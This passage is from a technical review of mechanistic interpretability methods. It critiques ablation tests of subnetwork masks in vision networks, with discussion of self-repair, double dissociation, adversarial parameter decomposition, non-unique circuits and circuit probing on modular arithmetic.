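| Inside against Number | 0.03 to 0.12 | 0.24 and 0.32 |

Lepori and colleagues take the low overlap between the subroutines as support for a modular organization. How low it is depends on what chance would produce. For two masks of different sizes, which keep proportions p and q of the weights, the IoU expected by chance is

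pq / (p + q − pq)

In this network, each Inside mask keeps about 27 per cent of the weights and each Number mask keeps 14 to 16 per cent. For densities of 0.27 and 0.16, the formula gives a chance overlap of 0.11. Nearly all observed overlaps in the convolutional layers are lower, which might suggest that the network separates Inside and Number more than expected by chance.

But the comparison between subroutines didn't use whole masks. Lepori and colleagues took the weights common to all three masks for each subroutine, then compared the two cores. The Inside masks are almost identical, so their core holds about 26 per cent of the weights. The Number masks share only about a fifth of their combined weights in the convolutional layers. If they keep similar proportions in every layer, their core can hold at most about 6 per cent of the weights.

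The Inside and Number cores have an average IoU of 0.06 in the convolutional layers, close to the 0.05 expected by chance for sets of 26 and 6 per cent. Even if the Number core lay entirely within the Inside core, the IoU would be only 0.23. The low overlap is compatible with separate subnetworks, but it doesn't show that training separated them.

The agreement among masks for the same subroutine is more informative. Three random masks the size of the Inside masks would have an IoU of about 0.03, and three the size of the Number masks about 0.01. The Number masks agree with one another less than the Inside masks do, but still far more than chance predicts.

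However, the procedure may account for part of the near-perfect agreement on Inside, because a positive starting score would tend to keep weights in all three masks even if they hardly affect Inside.

### Removing random parts of the same size

The ablation test doesn't show whether deleting other weights from the same layers, equal in number, would have had the same effects. The sizes of the ResNet50 masks make this worth checking. The table gives the share of the masked weights that the first mask kept in each of the three networks:

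| Rule | Subroutine | Share kept in each network | Passed the ablation test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number-Contact | Contact | 42%, 4%, 31% | Yes |
| Inside-Number | Inside | 36%, 27%, 3% | Yes |
| Inside-Number | Number | 12%, 16%, 26% | Yes |
| Inside-Contact | Inside | 12%, 0.7%, 0.4% | No |
| Inside-Contact | Contact | 5%, 5%, 6% | No |
| Number-Contact | Number | 0.9%, 9%, 0.8% | No |

The subroutines that passed usually had much larger masks. A small mask may leave behind other weights that can do the same job, so the ablated model keeps the ability and fails the test. Deleting many weights may hurt a fragile subroutine more than a robust one, regardless of which weights are deleted. Fragility can't explain the double dissociation in Inside-Number, but it could explain the result for Contact in Number-Contact, where only one of the two removals had a selective effect.

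Deleting random sets of weights of the same size from the same layers would help settle this. Lepori and colleagues instead report controls that use untrained networks, although the circuit-probing experiments on GPT-2 include random sets of neurons.

Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, used a matched control of this kind on attention heads in three language models with about a billion active weights each (Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE). The four tasks included successor, where the model has to continue a sequence such as the days of the week, and greater-than, where it has to complete a span of years with a later year. For each task, Xu selected heads by where they direct their attention and replaced their outputs with average values. As a control, Xu did the same to an equal number of other heads chosen at random from the same layers, and repeated this ten times.

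| Model and task | Change in accuracy without the selected heads (percentage points) | Change without random heads from the same layers (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, greater-than | −69 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| OLMo, successor | −81 | −57.5 ± 18.1 |
| Pythia, successor | −38 | −21.0 ± 29.5 |
| OLMoE, successor | −2 | −21.3 ± 31.7 |

The greater-than result fits a specific circuit, because removing five selected heads nearly destroyed the ability, while removing five others from the same layers had no effect.

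In the successor experiment, removing the five selected heads from OLMo cut its accuracy from about 80 per cent to zero, but removing random heads also lowered it by 57.5 points on average. All five selected heads were in the first layer, which does early processing of the input, and Xu concludes that removing almost any five heads in that layer is destructive. In OLMoE, removing random heads had a larger effect than removing the selected ones.

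One random set of heads is not enough for this comparison. In an earlier run with a single random set, OLMo's score on the successor task fell by 40.7 points, which made the selected heads look twice as important as random ones. With ten sets, the ratio was 1.4.

The control can also be too strict. OLMo has 16 heads per layer. Five were selected, so Xu drew every random set from the other eleven. If some of those eleven also help with the successor task, the comparison will understate the importance of the selected heads. Xu therefore treats same-layer random removal as a weak baseline in the first layers and relies more on circuits that spread across later layers. This problem should be smaller for the ResNet50 masks, because most of them leave the early stages intact.

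Matched random removal compares different deletions on one task, while the ablation test for Inside and Contact compares one deletion on different tasks. A set of heads could pass Xu's control because it is far more important to the successor task than random heads are, but if it were also essential to every other task, it would not be a separate part.

### More than one subnetwork for the same job

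If each of the S subnetworks in an untrained network has probability q of performing well, the expected number of good ones is qS, so a network large enough to contain one probably contains many. A mask found by training is then one of several that would have worked.

The same thing can happen in trained networks. In the Inside-Number network, the three masks for Number shared only 13 to 37 per cent of their combined weights in each convolutional layer, so the searches did not find a single Number subnetwork. The Inside masks overlapped almost completely, as did the repeated masks that Csordás and colleagues trained on small image classifiers. How close a subnetwork is to unique evidently depends on the subroutine and the network.

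Spare subnetworks would explain why ablation sometimes fails to remove an ability. Lepori and colleagues ran an experiment that bears on this, though they don't present it as a test of the idea. They pruned the three Number-Contact networks, keeping only a sparse set of weights that still did the task well, and then repeated the subnetwork and ablation tests. The results closely matched those for the full networks. If spare copies had made Number fail the ablation test, we would expect pruning to delete some of them and make the test easier to pass. The similar results are therefore mild evidence against that explanation, but pruning may not have removed every copy.

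A recent result on fine-tuning seems to show non-uniqueness on a much larger scale. Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026), in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, trained Qwen2.5 language models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for correct answers to mathematics and sorting problems. They drew 20 random masks, each covering 1 per cent of the weights, and in each run trained only the weights in one mask. Nearly every mask gave results at least as good as training all the weights. The average IoU of two masks was 0.005, as expected by chance for masks of that size.

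Adewuyi and colleagues multiply the gradient by the mask, m ⊙ ∇L, rather than setting the weights outside the mask to zero. The weights outside the mask therefore keep their pretrained values and still take part in every computation, so all 20 trained models use the full network. A random 1 per cent of the weights on its own would almost certainly produce nonsense. The result therefore doesn't show that a language model contains at least 20 almost separate subnetworks that can each do mathematics, or that removing any one of them would have little effect.

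The result therefore concerns where a network can store a change. Adewuyi and colleagues argue that each step of this kind of training alters the model's behaviour in only a few independent ways, about 44 in the one model they measured. A few million randomly chosen weights are more than enough to make such changes, so it hardly matters which ones are trained. Performance held up when as little as 0.05 per cent of the weights were trained and collapsed below about 0.01 per cent. Restoring the trained weights to their old values would undo the improvement, even though the improved skill also relied on the other 99 per cent.

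To find out whether an *existing* function has several subnetworks, a researcher would have to keep the weights frozen and search again. After finding an Inside mask, for example, they could exclude its weights and train a second mask on the rest. If the second subnetwork also solved Inside cases, at least two sets of weights would be sufficient for Inside. The researcher would still need to run the same search on an untrained network as a control.

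## What removing a subnetwork can show about modularity

The ablation test for Inside and Contact relies on a short argument:

1. Removing a subnetwork harms Inside.
2. The same removal spares Contact.
3. Therefore, the network computes Inside separately from Contact.

The two observations support the conclusion only under three further assumptions. The first is that Inside failed because the network lost the weights that computed it, not because the deletion disrupted something else. The second is that Contact survived because it never used those weights, not because another part of the network took over. The third is that the difference between the two comes from which weights are missing, not from one skill being easier to break. Any of these assumptions can be false, but experiments can test each one.

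### What replaces the missing signal

Suppose a connection has a weight of 0.8 and the signal reaching it is always close to 5. It adds about 4 to the unit it feeds, whatever the image shows, so it carries almost no information. But if the unit responds only to positive totals and its total is usually about 2, setting the weight to zero lowers that total to about −2 and silences the unit for most images. Later layers then receive a pattern of signals that never occurred in training. If Inside then fails, we learn little about where the network computed it.

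*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains why transformers are vulnerable to this problem. All their components add their outputs to a shared running total, the residual stream, so zeroing an irrelevant component can disturb later components that matter. In the paper's experiments, circuits had to keep more components to perform well when the researchers set the others to zero.

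Zero is also an arbitrary choice, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out, because nothing makes it a neutral state for a component. Researchers have proposed several alternatives, which Li and Janson define side by side in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024):

| Replacement | What the removed component outputs instead | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Later layers may never have met this value |
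| Mean | Its average over a set of reference inputs | It may never actually output its average |
| Resampled | Its output on another input, chosen at random | Results are noisy, and later layers receive information about the wrong input |
| Counterfactual | Its output on a matched input that differs in the relevant respect | Every input needs a suitable match |
| Optimal | The constant that keeps the model's loss as low as possible | Finding the constant takes more training, which may repair some of the damage |

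For a single weight, mean replacement means removing the weight and adding its value times its average input to the unit's bias. In the example above, the unit's total would stay at about 2. Damage that appears with zeros and disappears with a mean or optimal constant therefore indicates an off-distribution effect.

The choice between zeroing and resampling can change the conclusion. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that the two methods gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons in language models.

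Lepori and colleagues set the removed weights to zero. This probably makes their ablation test more likely to miss a real separation than to show a false one, since a disturbance in the later layers should usually hurt Contact as well as Inside. The test could still show a false separation if the disturbance hurts Contact less than Inside.

### When other components compensate

A network can also obscure the effect of a removal. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a 7-billion-parameter language model recalling facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's importance both by how strongly its own output pushed towards the model's preferred answer and by how much that answer's score changed when they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts.

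McGrath and colleagues compared a layer's direct contribution to the answer's score with the drop in that score when they replaced the layer's output. The drop should be at least as large as the direct contribution, because later layers also lose anything they would have built on the missing output. For most prompts and layers it was smaller. In one example, after they replaced the output of attention layer 18, layer 20 pushed much harder towards the answer, and some later MLP layers that normally lower the answer's score lowered it less. They called this partial compensation the Hydra effect.

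The model was trained without dropout, so a network can learn to compensate without it. Lepori and colleagues also trained their base models without dropout, but whether their much smaller image networks learn to compensate is an open question.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same behaviour in single attention heads on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct word's score after a head is removed, minus the change in the head's direct contribution to that score. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the score, and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in many later heads across several model families, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes the model did better without the head.

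Some of this compensation requires no other component to take over. Before a transformer computes its scores, a step called LayerNorm divides the running total by a number S that measures its size. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the model shrinks the total, so S falls to S′ and the division scales up everything that remains. In a case where only this step can respond, Rushing and Nanda derive

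change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct contribution

If the original score is 15, the head contributed 0.5 and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, removing the head changes the score by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2 per cent rescaling offsets more than half of the 0.5 loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm may account for about 30 per cent of self-repair.

Changing the replacement doesn't remove the effect. For one head in a small model, on the words where it mattered most, the ratio exceeded 1 for 91 per cent of words when its output was resampled, 99 per cent when it was replaced with the mean and 100 per cent when it was replaced with zeros. The InstanceNorm layers in Lepori and colleagues' ResNets might produce a similar effect.

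Self-repair can hide the harm to Inside, so that the test misses a subnetwork the network uses. More seriously, it can make Contact look independent of weights it normally relies on. To check this, researchers can remove the subnetwork while holding the later layers' outputs, including their scaling factors, at their values in the intact network. If Contact fails with the later layers frozen but survives with them free, something compensated for the removal. The network can then do Contact without those weights but doesn't normally do so.

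Ablation also misses spare copies of a function that are always active. Researchers can find them by giving the network a corrupted input and restoring one copy's original signal, which brings the answer back. If the answer needs both of two parts, removing either breaks it, but restoring only one does not bring it back. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) attributes this contrast to Heimersheim and Nanda. Ablation suits the rule Inside-Contact because the rule needs both of its subroutines, but the network could still hold two copies of its Inside detector.

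### Shared weights

Suppose 100 weights trace the outlines in an image, 50 more use the outlines to compute Inside, and another 50 use them to compute Contact. A mask for Inside must include the first two groups. Inverting the mask removes the tracing weights that Contact also needs, so Contact fails too. The networks that learned to add and multiply probably had the same problem.

The remedy is to remove only the weights that are in the Inside mask but not the Contact mask, and then the reverse. If each removal harms only its own subroutine, and removing the overlap harms both, the two subroutines share one stage and are otherwise separate. A different replacement value helps only if Contact depended on a steady background signal from the shared weights, because it can't restore information that varies from image to image, such as where the outlines are.

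### Fragile skills and the double dissociation

Removing a subnetwork can also harm Inside and spare Contact because Inside is the more fragile skill. For example, a network might usually pick the odd image by a margin of 0.5 on Contact cases and 0.2 on Inside cases. If deleting any tenth of its weights reduces every margin by 0.3, every such deletion breaks Inside and leaves Contact working, even if the network matches templates.

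Deleting random sets of weights the same size as the subnetwork would show whether one skill is more easily damaged than the other. So would deleting a growing share of random weights and recording which skill fails first. Replacing values with something milder than zero, such as their mean, may reduce the damage enough that both skills survive, but it doesn't make them equally robust, so the difference may return with a larger deletion.

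Neuropsychologists, who infer the organization of the mind from the effects of brain injury, have long faced the same problem. Their standard answer is the double dissociation. For example, some patients read concrete words better than abstract ones, while another patient, known as CAV, showed the reverse. If abstract words were just harder to read, no patient should read them better than concrete ones. *Commentary on Thomas* describes how researchers took this pattern as evidence of separate modules for the two kinds of word. Others used the same reasoning about regular and irregular past tenses to argue that the brain has separate mechanisms for rules and words.

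Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, challenged the inference from double dissociations to modules with a network that converts a word's spelling into its meaning and pronunciation. "Cleanup" units pull a rough initial estimate of the meaning towards the nearest learned meaning. No part of the network specializes in abstract or concrete words. But damaging the connections from the spelling units mainly impaired abstract words, whereas damaging the connections from the meaning units to the cleanup units mainly impaired concrete words.

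The lesions did expose real parts of the network, but not the parts that the dissociation seemed to reveal. The same could happen with Inside and Contact. Contact may depend mostly on fine detail where two outlines meet, and Inside on the large-scale layout of the image. A network with separate channels for fine and coarse features could then show a double dissociation without having a detector for either relation. One could test this by measuring what else each removal damages. If removing the supposed Contact subnetwork also ruins the network's ability to tell a smooth outline from a jagged one, "fine detail" describes that subnetwork better than "Contact".

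In Plaut's simulations, random damage to either pathway sometimes produced the opposite deficit from the usual one. A researcher who needs only one patient with each deficit will therefore eventually find both, even if every patient has damage to the same pathway. Lepori and colleagues took a similar risk when they chose mask settings by the size of the ablation gap. Reporting the gap for all the settings would show whether the chosen one is typical.

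Researchers disagree about how far the challenge extends. Plaut's network had distinct pathways, and some modellers have concluded that networks with fully distributed processing don't produce genuine double dissociations.

Nick Chater, who co-wrote the reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn, accepts that double dissociations are not a general way to discover modules. But he argues that even a single dissociation can tightly constrain theories if whole classes of model can't reproduce it. For example, patients with phonological dyslexia can still read most familiar words but struggle with made-up ones, and some connectionist models of reading have trouble reproducing this pattern.

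On this view, the test for Inside and Contact compares models rather than proving that modules exist. A network that matches whole templates could show a single dissociation if its margins were uneven, but a double one would be difficult to produce. A double dissociation is therefore strong evidence against templates, but it doesn't show which separate parts the network has. Researchers who study artificial networks also have an advantage over neuropsychologists because they can make thousands of different lesions in copies of the same network, while neuropsychologists have to compare different brains with whatever injuries they happen to have.

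### Removing weights only partly

A more recent report from the interpretability company Goodfire and its collaborators, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), argues that subnetworks found by learned masks probably don't reflect how a network computes. It names the masks of Csordás and colleagues and a related method. The objection also concerns the work of Lepori and colleagues, who use the same kind of mask.

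A mask search tests only one configuration, with the chosen weights at full strength and all others at zero. But if the other weights play no part in the task, setting them to any combination of strengths between zero and full shouldn't matter. Suppose two weights outside the mask push the answer's score by +3 and −3. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so the search discards them, but removing only one shifts the score by 3. Adversarial ablation searches for such cases by using an optimizer to find the strengths that do the most damage. Bushnaq and colleagues think learned masks are very unlikely to pass this test.

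Another objection is that masks may use the wrong unit of analysis. A mask keeps or deletes individual weights, but a network may spread one computation over many weights that also serve other computations. The same mask is also used for a whole task, though the weights that matter may differ between inputs.

The argument about robustness is a prediction about other researchers' masks, and Bushnaq and colleagues don't report testing any. The prediction also needs adjusting for compositional tasks. Csordás and colleagues' addition masks should reproduce what the whole network does when it adds, so restoring other weights shouldn't hurt performance. But an Inside mask isolates something the whole network never outputs, so restoring the Contact weights should change the subnetwork's answers on puzzles where some of the matching shapes touch and others don't.

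A fair version would use the puzzles in which all three matching images follow the whole rule. Both the intact network and a good Inside subnetwork solve the Inside cases among these, so networks with weights at intermediate strengths should solve them too. For the ablation test, an optimizer could set each weight in the Inside subnetwork anywhere between zero and full strength, searching for the combination that most reduces performance on Contact. If performance held up, that would be much stronger evidence that Contact doesn't depend on those weights than the result of one complete deletion.

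### Decomposing the weights

Bushnaq and colleagues propose an alternative that they call adversarial parameter decomposition. Instead of sorting weights into those to keep and those to delete, it rewrites the frozen weights as a sum of simpler pieces:

1. It writes each weight matrix, the grid of weights between two layers, as a sum of "subcomponents". Each subcomponent responds to one pattern of incoming signals and writes one pattern of outgoing signals. One extra piece holds whatever the sum misses, so together the pieces equal the original weights.
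2. A second network learns to estimate, for every word in a text, how important each subcomponent is, as a number g between 0 and 1.
3. Each subcomponent then gets a strength of g + (1 − g) × r, where r lies between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the subcomponent stays at full strength. If g is 0, it can have any strength. If g is 0.4 and r is 0.5, its strength is 0.7.
4. The program draws some values of r at random, and an adversary chooses others to push the output as far as possible from the original model's.
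5. Training adjusts the subcomponents and the importance estimates so that the output stays close to the original in both cases. Penalties favour using few subcomponents for each word and using each of them rarely.

Two pieces that cancel each other can't both count as unimportant under this scheme, because the adversary would remove just one.

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, except for the parts that convert words to and from lists of numbers. This produced about 10,000 active subcomponents, of which an average of 205 mattered for any one word. The original model's prediction loss was 2.71. The loss was 2.72 with every subcomponent at full strength, 2.84 with random strengths for the unimportant ones, and 2.94 with only the subcomponents whose importance was above zero. The original model had reached a loss of about 2.94 after 12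 per cent of its training compute.

The adversary did far more damage. The table shows how far the model's predictions moved from the original ones, measured by KL divergence, which is zero for identical predictions:

| Steps the adversary took | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that their decomposition is "clearly not at all robust" to 160 steps or more. They also argue that complete robustness would be the wrong goal. A network's inactive parts each add a little noise, which normally averages out. An unconstrained adversary could remove all the parts with negative noise and keep those with positive noise, and the total would drown out the network's answer. Their evaluation therefore makes the adversary use the same strengths for a whole batch of texts, so that it has to find systematic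 flaws. They have not settled how much robustness is enough, so failure under a strong adversary would not by itself discredit an Inside mask either.

One case study gives the best evidence that the adversary matters. Given an opening angle bracket, the letter u, a comma and the letter v, the model assigns the closing bracket a probability of 0.547. A search without an adversary found 14 subcomponents that made the right prediction on their own, but they failed completely under adversarial ablation. For a shorter version of the prompt, a search with an adversary kept 162 subcomponents. This supports the worry about learned masks, though these masks select subcomponents for one prompt, whereas the Inside mask selects weights for a whole class of puzzles.

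The same case study contains a clear example of how the damage from a removal can be misleading. Removing one subcomponent in the last attention layer essentially destroyed the prediction, but removing the layer's other relevant output subcomponents lowered the probability only to 0.498. Bushnaq and colleagues think the critical subcomponent mainly sets the typical size of the signals that later parts receive and does nothing specific to brackets. Their claim that working on weights avoids having to choose a replacement value for a missing signal seems too strong, because removing a piece of a weight matrix also removes its average contribution.

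The method addresses the complaint about individual weights better than the complaint about robustness. Its subcomponents can span several of a network's visible units. In one layer, a single pair of subcomponents drives attention to recent words in several heads, and removing one of the pair greatly weakened that attention. A mask over heads would have split this function across those heads.

Other checks gave mixed results. Bushnaq and colleagues rewrote one subcomponent by hand so that the model completed emoticons with a surprised face, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples did the same with fewer side effects. In *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project on the same model, training improved when the author restricted it to a single subcomponent whose description mentioned only German. That improvement is some evidence that the subcomponents correspond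 to something real in the model.

In an online post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers also express doubts about most existing methods for finding subnetworks. A commenter asked whether their own method depends on each component mattering for only a few words, which may not be true of the circuits people most want to understand. One of the researchers replied that the method can find components that are almost always in use, but would have trouble separating two circuits in the same layer that are both needed for every word.

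Inside and Contact may be a case of this kind. The network needs both relations to recognise an image that follows the rule, and three of the four images in every training puzzle follow it. A method that separates parts by when they matter can therefore use only the odd image in each puzzle. Masking avoids this problem by training on new puzzles that depend on just one relation, but this makes it easier for the mask to create the separation itself.

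### Whether there is one right answer

Bushnaq and colleagues also ran their decomposition with different random seeds. The closest matches between subcomponents in two runs had an average similarity of 0.28, where 1 means identical. The untrained starting points had an average of 0.01. They doubt that a network has a single correct decomposition.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls a circuit ε-faithful if its accuracy is at most ε below the full model's. A model has strongly non-unique circuits if two ε-faithful circuits for the same task have a low intersection over union (IoU). For example, if the full model scores 95 per cent and ε is 2 points, two circuits that score 94 and 93 per cent and share 5 per cent of their combined connections would qualify.

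In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues examined networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. They found several circuits that reproduced a network's behaviour without error, and several valid interpretations of a single circuit. Different algorithms could also match the same network's internal signals perfectly. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* also found alternative sets of sufficient neurons in pretrained language models. These were common when a model had low confidence in its answer and rarer when its confidence was high.

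If two circuits for the same task can have almost no weights in common, a low IoU between an Inside mask and a Contact mask doesn't show that the two subnetworks do different things. This possibility weakens the ablation argument less, because a network separates the two subroutines if there is some set of weights whose removal destroys Inside but leaves Contact intact. There may be other such sets, though, so calling this one "the" Inside detector would require checking for them.

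Different circuits for the same task may or may not be interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) cites work in which changing the input statistics while keeping the task fixed produced structurally distinct circuits that carried out the same computation. The paper's own circuits, which came from varying defensible choices in the analysis, were not functionally interchangeable. It also cites a finding by Miller and colleagues that seemingly minor choices about how to ablate a model can greatly change a circuit's score. For Inside and Contact, the natural precaution would be to repeat the ablation test with several masks and replacement values, and to report how often the double dissociation appears.

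## Circuit probing: finding the neurons that compute an intermediate variable

Researchers could train a mask for Inside because they could build puzzles whose answer depends only on Inside. They can't build such puzzles for many of the steps a network might take. A language model that continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" has presumably computed that "keys" is plural, but it never outputs the word "plural", so we can't train a mask for that step directly on the model's answers.

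An intermediate variable is a quantity that a network may compute on the way to its answer. Lepori and colleagues designed circuit probing to find the neurons that compute such a variable. The method trains a mask over a block's neurons so that the block's outputs group by the variable's value, then removes the neurons that the mask kept and tests the model.

### Why an ordinary probe is not enough

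The classifier in an ordinary probe may learn a variable by itself, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes two other ways a probe can succeed when the network doesn't use the variable. The classifier may pick up a feature that is only correlated with the variable, as a word's frequency is with its part of speech. The signals may also contain the variable even though no later layer uses it.

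*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports mismatches between what a probe can decode and what affects the answer in vision transformers that count objects. By the middle layers, a linear probe could read the count with about 90 per cent accuracy from the CLS token, a special position that gathers information for the answer, but replacing the signal there didn't change the model's answer. The positions that showed the objects contained only weak traces of the total count, yet replacing their signals could flip the answer.

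Removing what a probe has found is a more direct test. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) applied this test to models that solve problems by repeatedly updating two internal states. Linear probes could read information about the problem from these states, but removing the directions the probes relied on changed performance little, or about as much as random removals did.

### The algorithm

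Each attention or MLP block in a transformer reads the residual stream and adds a list of numbers, or vector, to it. Lepori and colleagues reasoned that if some neurons in a block compute whether the subject is singular, the vectors they produce should fall into two groups, one for singular subjects and one for plural ones. The procedure is as follows:

1. Choose an intermediate variable and label every example with its value.
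2. Freeze the model, choose one attention or MLP block, and give each neuron in the block a mask entry.
3. Run a batch of examples through the model and record the masked block's output at one position, usually the last word.
4. Adjust the mask so that outputs for the same value point in similar directions and outputs for different values point in different ones, while keeping few neurons.
5. Store the output for one randomly chosen example of each value, and classify new examples by the stored output nearest to theirs.
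6. Invert the mask and test the ablated model on its original task.

Step 4 uses the soft nearest neighbours loss, which Frosst, Papernot and Hinton (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss*, developed from an earlier version to measure how mixed up different classes are inside a network. In circuit probing the quantity to minimize is

−(1/b) Σᵢ log(Sᵢ / Aᵢ) + λ(m₁ + m₂ + … + m_d)

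Here b is the number of examples in the batch. Aᵢ is the sum of e^cos(i, k) over every other example k, and Sᵢ is the same sum over only those that share example i's value. cos(i, k) is the cosine similarity of the outputs for examples i and k, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The last term is the penalty on the size of the mask.

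Frosst and colleagues explain the loss by imagining that each example randomly draws one of the others as its neighbour, with closer examples more likely to be drawn. Sᵢ / Aᵢ is the probability that example i draws a neighbour with the same value, so the loss falls as this probability rises.

For example, suppose a block has two neurons, A and B. Neuron A outputs 1 for a singular subject and −1 for a plural one. Neuron B outputs 2 if the subject is a person and −2 if it is a thing. The block's outputs are then (1, 2) for "pilot", (1, −2) for "key", (−1, 2) for "pilots" and (−1, −2) for "keys". With both neurons in place, "pilot" is more similar to "pilots" (0.6) than to "key" (−0.6), because neuron B's outputs are larger in magnitude than neuron A's.

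| Neurons kept | Probability of drawing a neighbour with the same number | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| Only A | 0.79 | 0.24 |
| Only B | 0.11 | 2.24 |

Training would therefore remove B and keep A. Unlike subnetwork probing, it does not need a new output layer, because the loss compares the block's outputs with one another.

Lepori and colleagues train the mask by continuous sparsification, the gradual method they also used for Inside and Contact. But here they start every score at zero, so the penalty alone can push an unhelpful neuron's score below the threshold. They also use the same settings throughout, except for a lower λ in larger models, instead of selecting settings by the ablation gap.

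The test in step 5 is deliberately strict. With one stored example per value, the classifier can learn almost nothing, so the grouping has to come from the masked block. The test is also stricter than the loss, which, as Frosst and colleagues point out, can be low even when the examples of one class form several widely separated clusters, provided that each cluster contains only that class. A single stored example represents only one of those clusters, so the classifier will tend to misclassify examples from the others.

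Lepori and colleagues state that the ablation in step 6 assumes the neurons compute the variable and do nothing else. They consider this unlikely to be completely true, since neurons typically have several functions, but they hope the penalty reduces the problem by keeping the circuits small.

### What the alternatives assume

No earlier method both measures how well a network's components sort inputs by a variable and identifies components to remove. Lepori and colleagues therefore compared circuit probing with two kinds of probe and three ways of testing causes:

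| Method | What it does | What it has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Reads the variable from a weighted sum of the network's signals | The network uses what a weighted sum can read |
| Nonlinear probe | Reads the variable with a small neural network | The probe doesn't compute the variable itself |
| Amnesic probing | Erases everything a linear classifier could use to read the variable, then tests the model | The erasure leaves other information intact |
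| Counterfactual embeddings | Changes a signal until a probe reads a different value, then returns it to the model | The probe and the model read the variable from the same features |
| Causal abstraction analysis | Transplants part of a signal from one input to another and checks whether the answer changes as predicted | The researcher knows how all the variables combine to give the answer |

Causal abstraction analysis makes the assumption that is hardest to meet outside simple tasks. To predict what should happen when "singular" replaces "plural" in a language model, we would need to know fully how the model chooses its next word. Circuit probing requires only a hypothesis about one intermediate variable.

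### Two ways to subtract squares

Lepori and colleagues first tested circuit probing on a problem with two obvious solutions. They trained a one-layer transformer to compute a² − b² modulo 113 (the remainder after dividing by 113). Because a² − b² equals (a + b)(a − b), the network could square both numbers and subtract, or multiply their sum by their difference. If a is 12 and b is 3, 144 − 9 and 15 × 9 both give 135, and the remainder is 22.

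The inputs a and b ranged from 0 to 112, which gives 12,769 pairs, and the network trained on 60 per cent of them. It received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so it had to learn the arithmetic from examples. Lepori and colleagues then searched the attention block for a², −b², a + b and a − b. The table gives each method's success there, with the model's accuracy after removal of the circuit in the last column:

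| Variable | Circuit probing | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe | Causal abstraction | Accuracy without the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a² | 99% | 100% | 100% | 98% | 0.8% |
| −b² | 99% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 0.9% |
| a + b | 1% | 0% | 1% | 1% | 100% |
| a − b | 1% | 0% | 1% | 1% | 100% |

All four methods favour the two squares over a + b and a − b as the intermediate variables. The searches for a + b and a − b returned empty masks, so ablation removed nothing and had no effect.

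Circuit probing's 99 per cent accuracy is best compared with about 50 per cent, which a block could reach without computing any square. Every square except 0 comes from two numbers, since a and 113 − a have the same square modulo 113. For example, 2 and 111 both give 4. If the stored example for the value 4 comes from a = 2, a block that only passes on which number it received would classify other cases of a = 2 correctly and usually get a = 111 wrong. To reach 99 per cent, the circuit has to treat pairs such as 2 and 111 alike.

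However, it doesn't show that the circuit represents the number 4. The loss depends only on which examples share a label, so a² gives the same result as any other quantity that groups a with 113 − a and separates the remaining pairs. For the same reason, the probe can't distinguish b² from −b². This is enough to rule out the factorized solution, but it doesn't show how the network represents the squares.

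The other causal methods gave less clear results. Amnesic probing cut accuracy to 1.8 per cent when it erased either square, but also to about 35 per cent when it erased a + b or a − b, which the network doesn't seem to use and the linear probe couldn't read. Lepori and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt amnesic probing when linear probes perform poorly. Each variable also has so many possible values that erasing any one variable may remove much of the signal.

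Counterfactual embeddings failed in the opposite way. The researchers changed the signals so that the linear probes read a different value in every case, but the model gave the corresponding answer at most 1 per cent of the time. Lepori and colleagues conclude that the changes altered the probes' readings but destroyed the signal for the rest of the model. Taken alone, the result would suggest that the network doesn't use a².

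Further training gave independent evidence. If the network already computes a², it should learn the task "a² modulo 113" faster than an untrained network. The network did, and it learned a + b more slowly than an untrained network.

The ablation results in the table are weaker evidence than they seem. Each circuit contained about 53 per cent of the parameters, so the two must overlap. Removing a random half of the block might also have ruined the model, and Lepori and colleagues report no such control for this experiment. The case for a² and b² therefore rests more on the probing accuracy, the transplants and the further training.

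### A circuit that forms before the network generalizes

Circuit probing agreed with linear probes in that experiment but not in a study of grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and only much later starts to get new ones right. Lepori and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on a² + b modulo 113, using a third of the possible pairs. Accuracy on new pairs rose slowly for the first 10,000 epochs, then climbed quickly and was nearly perfect by epoch 17,500.

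Earlier work by Neel Nanda and colleagues showed that the mechanism behind such a jump can develop continuously, but they had to reverse-engineer the network's whole algorithm to find this. Lepori and colleagues only had to guess that the network computes a². They ran circuit probing on the attention block throughout training. Its accuracy for a² rose gradually and passed 90 per cent before epoch 10,000, when the network still did badly on most new pairs. Linear and nonlinear probes decoded a² perfectly almost from the start.

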